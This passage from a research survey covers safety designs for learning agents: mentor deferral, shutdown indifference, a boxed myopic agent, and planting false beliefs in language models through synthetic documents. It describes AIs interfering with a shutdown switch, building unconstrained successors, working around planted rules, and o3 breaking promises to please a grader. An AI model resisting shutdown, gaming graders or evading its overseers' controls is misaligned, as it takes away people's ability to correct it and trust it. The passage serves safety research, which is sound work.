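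Doing nothing is worth 0, so the Golden Handcuffs agent lets the town flood. It does not call a mentor, because 0 is above −1. Only a random hand-over could save the town. With L at 0, opening the gate would be worth 0.891, so the agent would do it.

The 2020 agent might do better here, because it is more likely to call the mentor when the mentor could earn much more. If its sampled hypotheses predict that the mentor would earn 0.9 and its own pessimistic value is close to 0, it has about a 45 per cent chance of calling the mentor at each step.

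By contrast, if an unprecedented disaster is about to happen whatever the agent does, every action completes the event, so both agents call a mentor if β or L is high enough. But they may call only at the last moment. Cohen notes that "an action that will probably cause the disaster later" is itself an event, so the theorem can protect against it too. However, predicting a disaster may take much more computation than recognizing one, which may make this event too complex for the theorem to cover.

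### Harm that is neither new nor simple

The precedent theorems do not protect against kinds of harm that have already happened. If a mentor once misled a customer, the agent may be free to mislead customers too, although Golden Handcuffs can require many precedents first. The theorems may also fail to prevent harm that builds up in small, familiar steps, such as pollution. The agent would stop at a threshold such as "the total exceeds 1,000 tonnes" only if it could calculate the total from its record, β or L was high enough, and no mentor had already crossed the threshold.

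Complicated harms require more caution, and each increase in caution also blocks more harmless actions. A fire that destroys a building may have a short description in terms of what the agent observes, but a slow loss of public trust may not. If the loss leaves no trace in the agent's record, the theorems do not apply to it. The theorems are therefore most useful against sudden, recognizable catastrophes.

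### What the mentor must get right

Both safety results allow the mentor to cause the event, so they protect people only if the mentor would not cause it. The agent hands over control in situations that are unfamiliar to it, and these may be unfamiliar to the mentor too. Ebtekar and Cohen add that each mentor has to act in conditions shaped by what other policies have done, and they call for research into whether mentors can remain safe in those conditions.

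An agent can also prepare an event that the mentor then completes. In the coin example, suppose the event is an observer becoming 99 per cent sure that the choices do not come from a fair coin. Because the agent favors the better action, this is certain to happen eventually. If β is close to 1, the theorem implies that the mentor will probably make the choice that brings the observer to 99 per cent. The agent has then respected precedent, even though its own choices supplied most of the evidence.

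A mentor that takes over may also have too little control. Ebtekar and Cohen warn that the agent might already have created a successor without the same constraints, in which case switching off the original might not stop the successor.

### From idealized agents to programs

The Golden Handcuffs agent is uncomputable because it uses AIXI's prior. The 2020 agent can use a narrower set of hypotheses, but it is far too slow unless that set is very simple. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks approximate the ideal predictor well enough for existing methods to implement their design. SOOPER already uses a rough substitute. It trains several neural networks and treats their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty, but this measure will not reveal a danger that all the networks fail to predict.

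Cohen suggests replacing the search for the worst hypothesis with an adversary, a second program that looks for a simple account of the past under which the agent's plan turns out badly. But he accepts that such approximations could destroy the safety guarantees. Bengio and colleagues raise a related problem for their guardrail. If a neural network estimates the risk, the agent proposing actions might learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

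## Learning about danger from a mentor

In the Heaven or Hell problem, an agent can't find out by itself which door leads to Heaven without risking Hell, but it can learn safely by watching someone who already knows. Cohen's post *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* advises against letting agents explore at all and recommends that a person or other trusted entity explore for them. Pessimistic agents already use mentors this way, but an agent can also learn from a mentor without assuming the worst.

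### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues designed Mentee, the agent that did best in their maze with traps. It has one set of probabilities for hypotheses about the world and another for hypotheses about how the mentor behaves. At each step, it works as follows:

1. It estimates how much it would learn, in bits, from watching the mentor for one step, two steps, three steps and so on.
2. It turns these estimates into a probability of deferring to the mentor, which is higher the more it expects to learn.
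3. If it defers, the mentor chooses the action, and Mentee updates both sets of probabilities. Otherwise it takes the action that a Bayes-optimal agent would take, and updates only its beliefs about the world.

One-step runs can add at most 1/2 to the probability of deferring, two-step runs at most 1/6, and three-step runs at most 1/12. A run that looked informative at the start keeps adding to this probability until the run would have ended. Mentee decides at each step whether to defer, so it may not watch the whole run, but counting the run until its end gives Mentee some chance of doing so.

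Mentee has less left to learn as it gains experience. Suppose the mentor pulls a slot machine and Mentee considers every chance of winning equally likely. Watching the first pull gives Mentee about 0.28 bits of information about the chance of winning. After Mentee has watched 98 pulls, half of them wins, watching another gives it about 0.007 bits.

Cohen and colleagues proved that Mentee's probability of deferring tends to zero and that, in the long run, it earns at least as much as the mentor would from the same position. The proof assumes that Mentee's hypotheses include the true world and the mentor's true policy, and that Mentee does not become ever more far-sighted. Like Inq, Mentee has only a finite amount to learn. Once little of that is left, it can accurately forecast what the mentor's policy would earn, and it would switch to that policy if it earned more than its own.

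AIXI learns to forecast only the value of its own policy, so a false belief about any other policy can last. Mentee also learns the value of the mentor's policy. The agent with a dogmatic prior, described earlier, kept pressing the left lever because it expected hell if it ever did anything else. A mentor who pressed the right lever once, using the agent's own controls, would refute that belief. This works only if the agent assumes that the world responds to an action the same way no matter who chose it.

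In the maze test, the mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Each source of reward was at least five moves from the start and gave a reward of 1 three-quarters of the time. On average over 20 runs, Mentee also collected more reward than the mentor. It deferred to the mentor on about 6.7 per cent of its steps. Mentee could collect more because it stayed near a source of reward when the mentor would have wandered away, although it was slow to return when the mentor led it elsewhere. The test favoured Mentee because the mentor knew where every trap was and the policies Mentee considered included the mentor's actual rule.

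Mentee defers to its mentor when it expects to learn from watching, not when its own next action is risky. If it wrongly expects an untried action to bring a reward of 1 forever, it may take that action without deferring. Cohen and colleagues call Mentee's exploration safe but don't guarantee that the agent as a whole is safe, because it could still destroy itself while acting on a mistaken generalization.

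### Checking each action before taking it

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes an agent that checks whether an action is safe before taking it. At each step, the agent either acts or delegates the choice to a mentor, whom Kosoy calls an advisor. After delegating, it sees what the advisor did and what followed.

The advisor must be "sane", meaning that it never takes an action that destroys long-term value and that, in every situation, it has more than some minimum probability, ε, of taking an action that is best in the long run. Earlier versions of the theory required more of the advisor. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the advisor knew both the environment and the reward, while the agent knew neither. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* explains that this advisor had to be more likely to choose the best action than any other.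 The later version drops this requirement but lets the agent see its own rewards.

Kosoy's agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the world and the advisor. Like a Thompson agent, it draws one at random and follows the best policy for it for a fixed period. Before each action, it checks whether a sane advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe whichever hypothesis is true, and the agent takes it; otherwise it lets the advisor act.

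Suppose three hypotheses remain, and the advisor would take an action with probability 0.2 under the first, 0.1 under the second and 0 under the third. The action might be a trap if the third is true, so the agent delegates. As evidence comes in, the agent drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. Once it has dropped the third, it can take the action itself. In the problem with two doors, one delegation is enough, because a sane advisor never opens the door to the trap.

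The agent can do much better than its advisor. Suppose there are ten harmless slot machines and only one pays. An advisor who picks machines at random is sane if ε is below 0.1, but earns only a tenth of what is possible. The agent learns which machine pays and then plays it almost all the time.

Kosoy proved limits on how much reward the agent loses and how many times it delegates to its mentor. Both limits depend on how far ahead the agent looks, which is about 10,000 steps at a discount factor of 0.9999. If the agent looks 10,000 times further ahead, the limit on total lost reward becomes 1,000 times larger, so the limit on the share of reward lost falls to a tenth of its earlier value. The limit on delegations becomes only ten times larger, though there is a small chance that the agent exceeds it.

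However, the limits are loose and rise steeply with the number of hypotheses. With ten hypotheses, four actions and an ε of 0.1, the limit on lost reward is higher than the largest possible loss until the horizon exceeds about 32 million steps. This holds if the theorem's unspecified constant is 1 and recoverable mistakes lose no reward. The agent may do much better than the theorem guarantees.

The safety check also depends on an advisor who never takes a dangerous action. An action counts as safe if the advisor has any chance of taking it, however small. If a real advisor enters a particular trap once in a billion opportunities, the assumption fails, and the theorem no longer limits the agent's chance of entering that trap.

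### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Kosoy's agent has to keep a probability for every hypothesis, which is impractical in a complicated world. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces these probabilities with a measure of how similar two situations are.

In this model, each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The agent tries to maximize the product of these chances, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Even small risks add up over many steps, so a low average risk is not enough. The agent never observes the risks and learns only by asking the mentor, who shows it the right action for the current situation.

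To learn from past answers, the agent relies on an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. If the mentor has chosen an action in one situation, taking it in another increases the risk by at most L times the distance between the two situations, where L is a fixed number. In their example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer. If L is 0.1 per millimetre, using the answer for the first spot on the second adds at most 1 percentage point of risk. If the danger jumps at 3 mm, the measure of distance has to place the two spots far apart.

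This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent that asks less and less often can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Imagine a line of possible situations divided into 10,000 sections, where knowing the correct action in one section doesn't help the agent predict it in another. An agent that asks 1,000 times in a million steps learns the correct action for at most a tenth of the sections. It guesses in the rest and makes about 450,000 mistakes. If L is 1, each mistake has an average 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but over all those mistakes the agent's chance of avoiding one is about 1 in 77,000.

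The agent can succeed if the mentor follows a simpler kind of rule, such as "operate on any spot above a certain size". Roughly, the rule must be one that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. The agent keeps a weight for each candidate rule and uses the weights to choose an action. It then finds the most similar situation in which the mentor chose that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor what to do. It also asks occasionally at random, to improve the weights. The weights keep mistakes rare, and asking in unfamiliar situations keeps each mistake from being very dangerous.

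*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends this to an agent that must also earn reward, in a world with infinitely many states and no way back from some of them. Plaut and colleagues compare the agent's total reward with that of a mentor who starts from the same place and acts alone. Unlike asymptotic optimality, this comparison counts past mistakes. If the mentor goes through the door to heaven and the agent goes through the door to hell, the agent's shortfall grows at every later step.

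They proved that both the shortfall and the number of requests for help grow more slowly than the number of steps. If a single number describes each situation, both grow roughly as the 3/4 power of the number of steps. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, that means about 1,000 requests in 10,000 steps and a million in 100 million, so the agent asks for help on 10 per cent of steps in the shorter run and 1 per cent in the longer one. The average shortfall per step falls at the same rate. The total risk of catastrophe beyond the mentor's own also tends to zero as the planned running time increases, because an agent built to run longer applies a stricter test of familiarity.

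Real situations take more than one number to describe, and the guarantee weakens quickly as numbers are added. With ten numbers, the power is 21/22, and the share of requests would fall to 1 per cent only after about 10^44 steps. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that giving the agent a set of examples at the start could greatly reduce how often it has to ask. The agent also needs to judge perfectly how similar two situations are, and Plaut and colleagues call reliably detecting unfamiliar situations a major open problem.

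### A forced learning phase

These agents ask for help throughout their lives, though less and less often. Operators could instead do most of the teaching at the start. A participant in the online discussion of dogmatic priors proposed a "pure learning" phase, in which operators override the agent's controls and make it act against its prior. The participant thought designers should not look for one correct prior, because all universal priors should lead to the same result after a long enough learning phase, but conceded that an absurd prior would take extremely long to correct.

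This works well against the simplest false fears, because a single forced deviation can refute a threat of immediate punishment. But if the agent expects punishment to begin 1,000 steps later, the operators have to continue the phase for at least that long.

Another participant asked how the operators would know when the agent had explored enough. The agent might give a high probability to a world just like ours, except that blowing up the sun has wonderful results. Suppose an agent earning 0.5 per step gives this world a probability of 60 per cent and expects a reward of 1 per step forever after the explosion. It gives the other 40 per cent to a world where the explosion brings 0 forever. Nothing the operators can safely try would distinguish the two worlds, so the probabilities are still 60 and 40 per cent when the exploration phase ends. The agent expects 0.6 per step from blowing up the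 sun, which is more than the 0.5 it earns now, so it will do so once it has the means.

The critic concluded that a good prior makes forced exploration unnecessary, and that forced exploration can't reliably repair a bad one. Forced exploration would help only with priors known to become good after a certain amount of it, and the critic knew of none. The proposer replied that even an AI given the right prior could not work out all its consequences at once, so it would start with something less accurate and still need a learning phase.

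The proposer's reply gives a reason for a learning phase, but it does not address the sun example. Continued access to a mentor offers some protection in that case. Kosoy's agent would refuse to blow up the sun on its own as long as its list of hypotheses included one under which a sane advisor would never do so. Mentee has no such check and might blow it up.

### Strategies that no mentor tries

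A mentor can't show an agent the results of an action the mentor never takes. In the two-action example, the agent gave up on an unfamiliar action that might have begun to give rewards later. If the mentor always takes the safe action, Mentee learns nothing about the other action by deferring. Mentee can keep receiving rewards of 0.5 forever, and the theorem still holds because the mentor receives no more than that.

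Plaut and colleagues' agents aim only to do nearly as well as the mentor. Kosoy's guarantee is stronger, but it requires an advisor who sometimes takes the best action. The less often the advisor does so, the more the agent may have to delegate. If the minimum probability of the advisor taking the best action falls to a tenth of its former value, the limit on delegations becomes up to 5.6 times larger. The theorem doesn't cover strategies that no advisor would ever try.

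### Dangers that the mentor does not recognize

A mentor can sometimes protect an agent from a danger without recognizing it. Cohen and colleagues think letting a mentor veto the agent's actions is better than their own approach if the mentor can spot risky actions in time, because a veto interferes less with the agent. But a mentor may avoid a series of dangerous actions only because they are complicated and unfamiliar, and might not see the danger if the agent proposed them.

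Suppose a pilot has never flown a certain manoeuvre and may not know that it would break the wings. Kosoy's agent would not fly it alone while it thought that a sane advisor might always avoid it. The pilot's habits help Plaut and colleagues' agent if it notices that it has never seen the pilot do anything similar in such a situation. They protect Mentee only while the pilot is flying.

The mentor's habits may be dangerous in new conditions. Kosoy requires the mentor to be sane in every possible situation, including those that only the agent's own actions would bring about. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the agent will be nearly as safe as the mentor. They suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use such an agent.

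People also learn about danger from accidents they survive. Plaut and colleagues mention someone who becomes more careful about food after serious food poisoning. Their agent can't learn this way, because its only feedback is the mentor's choice of action. If the mentor keeps making the same mistake, a near miss will not change what the agent does.

### Whether the agent will ask at all

A mentor can't help an agent that has stopped asking, like the one in the earlier example that never asked a person for help again after one failed request. Mentee would behave differently because it decides when to defer based on what it could learn rather than the reward it expects.

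If a request to this person counts as deferring, Mentee would still learn about 0.07 bits from another one, a little under half as much as from the first. With the setting from the maze test, one-step runs alone would make Mentee ask about once in 270 steps. Acting without asking doesn't change this probability, so Mentee is certain to ask again eventually. It will keep asking, but more and more rarely as it learns whether the person is competent. The incomplete learning in that example therefore disappears, but Mentee makes some requests that it expects to reduce its reward.

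The other designs rule out the false belief from the start. Every hypothesis that Kosoy's agent considers includes a sane advisor, so the agent can't conclude that the advisor is useless or hostile. Plaut and colleagues' agent asks for help whenever a situation is unfamiliar, regardless of how earlier advice turned out. Both designs keep the agent from wrongly losing trust in a competent mentor, but they also prevent it from discovering that its mentor is incompetent.

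In all of these designs, the designers decide when the agent must ask. An agent that chooses whether to ask based on expected reward, as it does with any other action, can still decide not to. Mentee chooses each action as if it would choose all the later ones too, so its plans give it no reason to prevent the mentor from taking over. An agent that expected the mentor to take over, and to lose reward as a result, would have such a reason.

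## Planting false beliefs in an AI on purpose

An agent has no reason to resist a mentor's takeover, or a shutdown, if it thinks the event will never happen. Designers might therefore plant a false belief, a falsehood that they deliberately give an AI so that it behaves more safely. Golden Handcuffs is one such design, because its prior allows for terrible rewards that don't exist. Designers can get this kind of effect in four ways:

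- They can build the falsehood into the agent's prior.
- They can teach it in training, with misleading data.
- They can leave the agent's beliefs accurate but change what it wants, so that it acts as if it believed the falsehood.
- They can arrange the agent's surroundings so that the reassuring belief is true.

### A prior that guards one rule

A dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow a chosen policy because the agent expects hell, meaning the lowest possible reward forever, if it ever deviates. Designers could choose a safe policy, but they would have to write the whole policy as a program, and they could then run that program instead of AIXI. A prior that enforces only one rule would be more useful, because the agent could still learn everything else.

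Suppose an agent runs a town's waterworks, and the designers want it never to open a certain valve. They assign 99 per cent of its prior to worlds where opening the valve brings a reward of 0 at every later step, and 1 per cent to worlds where the valve works normally. The agent earns 0.5 per step with the valve closed, and in the normal worlds it would expect 0.9 per step from opening the valve. Under the false prior, its expected reward from opening the valve is only 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 per step, so it keeps the valve closed. It can still learn how to run the pumps.

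As with any dogmatic prior, the protection fails if the agent has too little to lose, such as when its owners are about to switch it off permanently.

An accident could also correct the false belief, because if a fault made the agent open the valve, a single normal reward would disprove the threat. If such faults happen once in a million steps on average, the belief has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million steps and less than a 0.01 per cent chance of lasting ten million. Designers could make the agent expect the punishment later, so that normal rewards just after an accident would not disprove it. But with a discount factor of 0.999, a punishment that starts 5,000 steps later would deter the agent less than 1 per cent as much as an immediate one.

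The agent may also find a way around the rule. If the threat applies only when the agent itself opens the valve, the agent can ask an engineer to open it. The designers have to foresee such workarounds and include them in the false worlds.

### Indifference to an event

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, described a way to make an AI ignore a possible event without deceiving it. The method changes the AI's utility function, which measures how much it values each outcome. Take an event that either shuts the AI down or leaves it running. For each history leading up to the event, the designers correct the utility of every outcome in which the AI is shut down:

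new utility = old utility − average old utility if shut down + average old utility if left running.

After this correction, the AI expects the same utility whether or not the shutdown happens.

For example, suppose an AI expects a utility of 10 if it keeps running and 0 if it is shut down, and the chance of a shutdown is 50 per cent. It can interfere with the switch, which reduces that chance to 10 per cent but lowers its utility by 1. With its old utility function, doing nothing is worth 5 and interfering is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−1) = 8, so the AI interferes. With the new function, doing nothing is worth 10 and interfering is worth 9, whether or not the AI is shut down, so it leaves the switch alone.

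Armstrong proved that the AI's decisions before the event don't depend on how probable the event is. Designers don't have to understand the AI's goals to use the method, because the correction works for any utility function.

However, the AI also stops preparing for the shutdown. Suppose saving its records would lower its utility by 0.1, but having them after a shutdown would add 3. Under the old utility function, saving them would raise its expected utility from 5 to 6.4. Under the new one, the correction cancels the gain but not the loss, so the AI doesn't save them. It behaves as if it were certain to keep running. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this kind of behavior "effective disbelief".

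The formula also breaks down if the AI works out that it is certain to be shut down, because the average utility of being left running becomes zero divided by zero. Armstrong therefore recommends tying the outcome to something like a quantum measurement, whose probability stays fixed. People probably can't sort all possible worlds by their histories, and leaving that job to the AI could be dangerous.

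An AI that can rewrite itself would probably keep the correction, since it would have no reason of its own to remove it. But another agent could give it a reason, for example by threatening to blow up every AI with such a utility function. The AI might also keep the correction but undermine its purpose by valuing defection more highly in worlds where the event never occurs.

### Caring only about a miracle

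A later online proposal extends indifference so that an AI acts as if it believed almost anything the designers choose. They send a signal down a wire that runs through a noisy gas. There is a minute chance that the gas molecules happen to wipe out the signal and replace it with a random one, which the proposal calls a thermodynamic miracle. The designers give the AI the same constant utility, C, in every world without a miracle. If a miracle has probability ε, a plan is worth

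(1 − ε) × C + ε × (the plan's expected utility if the miracle happens).

The first part is the same for every plan, as long as the AI can't affect ε. The AI therefore chooses as if the miracle were certain, although it knows the miracle almost certainly won't happen.

Now suppose the wire leads to a second AI, which turns on only if it receives a particular three-digit binary code, and the designers send that code. The first AI must choose between a plan that yields 10 if the second AI stays off and nothing if it turns on, and a plan that does the reverse. It knows the second AI will almost certainly turn on. But after a miracle, the code would be random, with a 1 in 8 chance of being correct. If ε is one in a million, the first plan adds 0.00000875 to the constant and the second adds 0.00000125. The first AI therefore plans for the second AI to stay off. The actual proposal uses a 100-digit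 code, which makes the chance of a correct random code about 1 in 10^30.

The correct code then arrives, as everyone expected. The AI still cares only about worlds with a miracle, and in the miracle worlds that are still possible, the gas has by chance replaced the code with an identical one. The AI therefore changes its plans to suit a second AI that is on. It knew in advance that it would almost certainly have to do this, but it gave this almost no weight, because its actions make no difference to its utility in nearly all the worlds where it would have to change its plans.

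The advantage of this pretended belief over a real one is that no evidence can refute it, because the AI already knows the truth. But the AI must be unable to make a miracle more likely. It would try to cause miracles if they offered it more utility than C, and to prevent them if they offered less.

One reader objected that the AI would give up anything in worlds without a miracle for a small gain in worlds with one. For example, it would accept a bet that pays a penny if the gas garbles the code but costs the town all its savings if the code gets through. In reality, the town would almost certainly lose its savings.

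Another reader replied that the AI behaves exactly like one that sincerely believes in the miracle, so its indifference adds no new danger. That is right if the AI can't affect the chance of a miracle or change its own utility function. But an AI that sincerely believed in the miracle would accept the bet too, so the danger comes with any firm false belief, however the designers produce it. They can use such a belief safely only where acting on it does little harm in the real world.

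### Making the belief true

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, instead designed an agent that comes to believe, correctly, that it has nothing to gain from influencing the outside world. They therefore call the agent unambitious. Its name is BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages, types replies and gives it rewards. It works in episodes and tries to maximize only the reward of the current episode. The episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps give a reward of 0. The current episode's rewards are therefore fixed before anything BoMAI has told the operator can affect the outside world.

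Suppose an episode has 100 steps and BoMAI earns 0.6 at each one. If it persuades the operator after step 40 to leave and gain it more power, it loses the remaining 60 rewards, which total 36. This might let it earn 1 at every step of all later episodes, but it gives those rewards no weight. An agent that valued them would make the exchange.

BoMAI learns how to earn reward partly from a human mentor, who sometimes takes over for a whole episode. It decides when to defer to the mentor in much the same way as Mentee, and it has the same long-run guarantee of earning at least as much reward as the mentor.

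The reassuring belief is true, but BoMAI still has to learn it. Its learning could be incomplete if it never tests how influencing the outside world would affect its rewards. The proof that BoMAI becomes unambitious therefore relies not only on the sealed room but also on a prior that limits how much information a hypothesis can store, and on an assumption that Cohen and colleagues tested only empirically. The proof also shows only that BoMAI will probably be unambitious eventually, not from the start.

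Like AIXI, BoMAI requires far too much computation to build. The room must also block every way information could get out, and the agent must not care about later episodes. If both conditions hold, a better reasoner should only become more certain of the belief, whereas it might discover that a planted belief is false.

### Teaching falsehoods to language models

AIXI's designers can choose its prior directly, but nobody can open a language model and type in a probability. Such a model learns from huge amounts of text, and its beliefs are spread across billions of numerical parameters. Researchers can, however, train it on more text. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, described how to plant a falsehood this way:

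1. Researchers write a detailed account of a world in which the falsehood is true.
2. A language model draws the key facts from this account and thinks of kinds of documents that might mention them, such as news articles, textbooks and memos.
3. It writes thousands of these documents, then revises them to make them more realistic and consistent.
4. The researchers train the target model on the documents as if they were ordinary text from its original training.

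Wang and colleagues say that a model believes something if it acts as if it were true in many contexts, and they leave open whether models have beliefs in a deeper sense. They tried to plant 12 falsehoods, mostly by training Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on 40,000 documents for each one. Some were plausible, such as the claim that twelve nations had bid to host the 2034 World Cup, when Saudi Arabia was the only bidder. Others were absurd, such as the claim that the results of arithmetic depend on where you are.

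The training worked for all but the most implausible falsehoods. In the strictest test, the model was given the true and false accounts side by side and had to work out which was more likely. The less plausible a falsehood was, the less strongly the model believed it in this test. One model used a false law of gravity to solve physics problems but identified it as false when given the real law alongside it.

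Wang and colleagues also tried the method as a safety measure. They taught a model false instructions for four dangerous activities, so that a user who got past its refusals would learn nothing useful. After a long prompt designed to break down those refusals, the model almost always gave the false instructions. It was about as capable as before, although it did slightly worse on a standard test of refusing harmful requests.

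### How deep the beliefs go

A model might repeat a falsehood without relying on it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) proposed three tests of what they call belief depth: whether the model uses the falsehood in related tasks, whether the belief survives scrutiny and argument, and whether the model represents the falsehood internally the way it represents things it knows.

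The researchers planted 24 falsehoods in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and compared document training with two other methods. These were stating the falsehood in the prompt, using the most convincing of 20 versions, and editing the parameters that seemed to store the fact. Editing did poorly throughout. Prompting worked well until someone challenged the model, which then often gave up the false belief.

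Training on documents produced more durable beliefs. One model learned that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. It then used the wrong temperature in code for a smart oven and factored it into an estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance costs. Such beliefs mostly survived four rounds of argument with another model. They also survived when the model was told that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles. False beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were weaker.

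Slocum and colleagues planted six falsehoods in another model, Qwen3-32B, and varied how long it reasoned before answering, up to about 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words). Longer reasoning did not consistently weaken the false beliefs. When the model considered both the true and the false answer, it usually stayed with whichever it had favored early on.

For the third test, they trained simple classifiers called probes to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity. Probes trained on ordinary facts usually classified the planted falsehoods as true. In a harder version of the test, the researchers planted 20 false and 20 true statements in a smaller model and trained probes on these and 20 other statements, each time leaving out one topic to test on. These probes identified most of the falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the model's original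 training data ended and three of the five about events shortly before.

The falsehoods that passed were also the easiest to believe. Many of the false claims about later events were already plausible to the original model, because the researchers had replaced surprising true events with less surprising false ones. A probe that detects a planted statement also doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up traces of that wording.

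A model trained in this way keeps its false belief in every conversation. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, instead trained a single model to believe whatever appeared in a marked part of its prompt. They trained it on documents about thousands of false facts, placing the relevant fact before each document, then tested it on facts it had never seen. They counted an answer as a success only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning its source. On simple questions, the success rate rose from 9 per cent before training to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after 10,000.

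The belief still held up less well under user pushback than one from ordinary document training. The researchers also rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt, which raised the success rate but may partly have taught the model not to reveal where the belief came from. Their main model had only 8 billion parameters. They recommend the method for research, not for models in public use.

### The same belief in models with different motives

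How a planted belief changes a model's behavior depends on what the model is trying to do. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses planted beliefs to find out what motivates a model. During reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores the model's answers. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards. These two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

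The researchers made two copies of a model. They trained one on documents saying that the grader rewards finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents saying the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. They used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training:

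| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when taught that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when taught that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was much more sensitive to what it thought the grader wanted. In another experiment, Højmark and colleagues compared an open OpenAI model with a copy trained to cheat on tests. The original shifted an average of 33 percentage points towards the grader's supposed preference, and the copy shifted 86.

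The table shows that planting a reassuring belief can work. The late version kept its promise 91 per cent of the time when it falsely believed that the grader rewards honesty. But it did so because it was pursuing the grader's approval, and the opposite belief made it break the promise almost as reliably. If such a model learned that no grader was watching, the planted belief would give it no reason to be honest.

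### Clashes with other knowledge

A model can detect when the consequences of a falsehood don't fit other facts. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance, for example, the length of the year might change. Document training is meant to prevent this problem by describing a whole world in which the falsehood is true, including an explanation for anything that seems to contradict it. But the consequences can be extensive. The false baking advice also recommended frozen butter, and a participant in an online discussion pointed out that a consistent world would then have to include cooks buying different things.

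The experiments suggest that planted falsehoods last if they contradict little else. Designers can choose falsehoods like that, but the one that would make an AI safe may not be among them. Many of the useful ones would concern the AI's own situation, and the AI keeps receiving evidence about that. Sutradhar and Roger do not claim that their model believes such falsehoods, because its behavior alone can't show whether it believes them or just goes along with the prompt.

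New evidence can also correct a planted belief. Suppose an agent starts 99.9 per cent sure of a false claim, and each observation is ten times more likely if the claim is false than if it is true. Three observations bring its confidence down to about 50 per cent. Wang and colleagues warn that a model which regularly deals with outside information may gradually correct itself in this way.

Incomplete learning would help designers who want a planted false belief to last. An agent taught to bake cakes at 450°F will burn them and may discover the truth, but an agent doesn't test an action that it fears enough. A planted fear should therefore last longer than a planted recipe. But a language model could still learn the truth by reading a report from somebody who took the action safely.

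### Spread to neighboring beliefs

Designers could make the agent completely certain of the falsehood, so that no evidence could change its mind. The agent would then have to explain any contrary evidence some other way. Suppose it is certain that 450°F is the right temperature for baking a cake, and it gives a 1 per cent chance to its thermostat being faulty. It expects a cake to burn with 90 per cent probability if the thermostat is faulty, but only 0.1 per cent if it works. After one burnt cake, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a faulty thermostat from 1 per cent to about 90 per cent. The agent now distrusts a thermostat that works, and this could affect much more than its baking.

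Language models also draw conclusions that their trainers did not intend. In preliminary experiments, Højmark and colleagues trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European Union law prefers a certain style of code. The model concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. The researchers call this belief transfer. They solved the problem for their measurement by teaching two opposite preferences at once, but designers who want to plant a single belief in a working AI may not be able to do the same.

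The documents can also affect a model's behavior regardless of what they claim. In the early version of o3, both sets of documents made broken promises much less common. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made the model think more about honesty.

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes a related kind of spread in models trained on liberal or conservative conversations. The effect weakened as questions moved further from politics, but the training still influenced results on a test for gender bias.

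Slocum and colleagues mixed the synthetic documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages, because otherwise the model brought up the planted falsehood in unrelated conversations. But this mixing may also make a model less likely to use the belief when it is relevant. In early experiments by Højmark and colleagues, models stated the planted belief when asked but often failed to use it in tasks, so the researchers left the web pages out.

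Document training can also weaken a model's general ability to tell what is real. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various people, places and things were real or fictional, and models with one planted falsehood became worse at telling them apart. The model that took its false facts from the prompt kept most of this ability, and its scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning did not fall.

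### Discovery by a capable reasoner

A planted belief is most useful in a very capable AI, which is also the most likely to recognize that it is false. One critic compared models to party members in Soviet Russia, who could repeat the official facts on the right occasions without necessarily believing them, and expected models to uncover more of the falsehoods as they got better at examining their own thinking.

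A researcher who works on the technique replied that the chatbot learns the claims from documents that look like web pages and isn't taught to recite anything. It then uses the claims in conversation without further instruction. When told about the technique and asked what is really true, it still gives the planted answer. Wang and colleagues also found that belief in absurd falsehoods stayed roughly constant across three Claude models of increasing ability. Slocum and colleagues report that the technique worked better in larger models in their tests.

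These results are evidence against the idea that any increase in ability weakens planted beliefs. But all of these models are far less capable than the best models of late 2026, and Wang and colleagues say more advanced models may find ways to recover the truth. The probes detected traces of most planted falsehoods inside the models, so a model that knew about the technique might learn to recognize them.

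Another participant in the discussion proposed a harder test. Researchers would plant 100 falsehoods, train the model to identify 50 of them as false, and see whether it could then identify the other 50. A model that failed would probably have no general way to detect planted beliefs. The participant doubted that the models in these experiments would pass.

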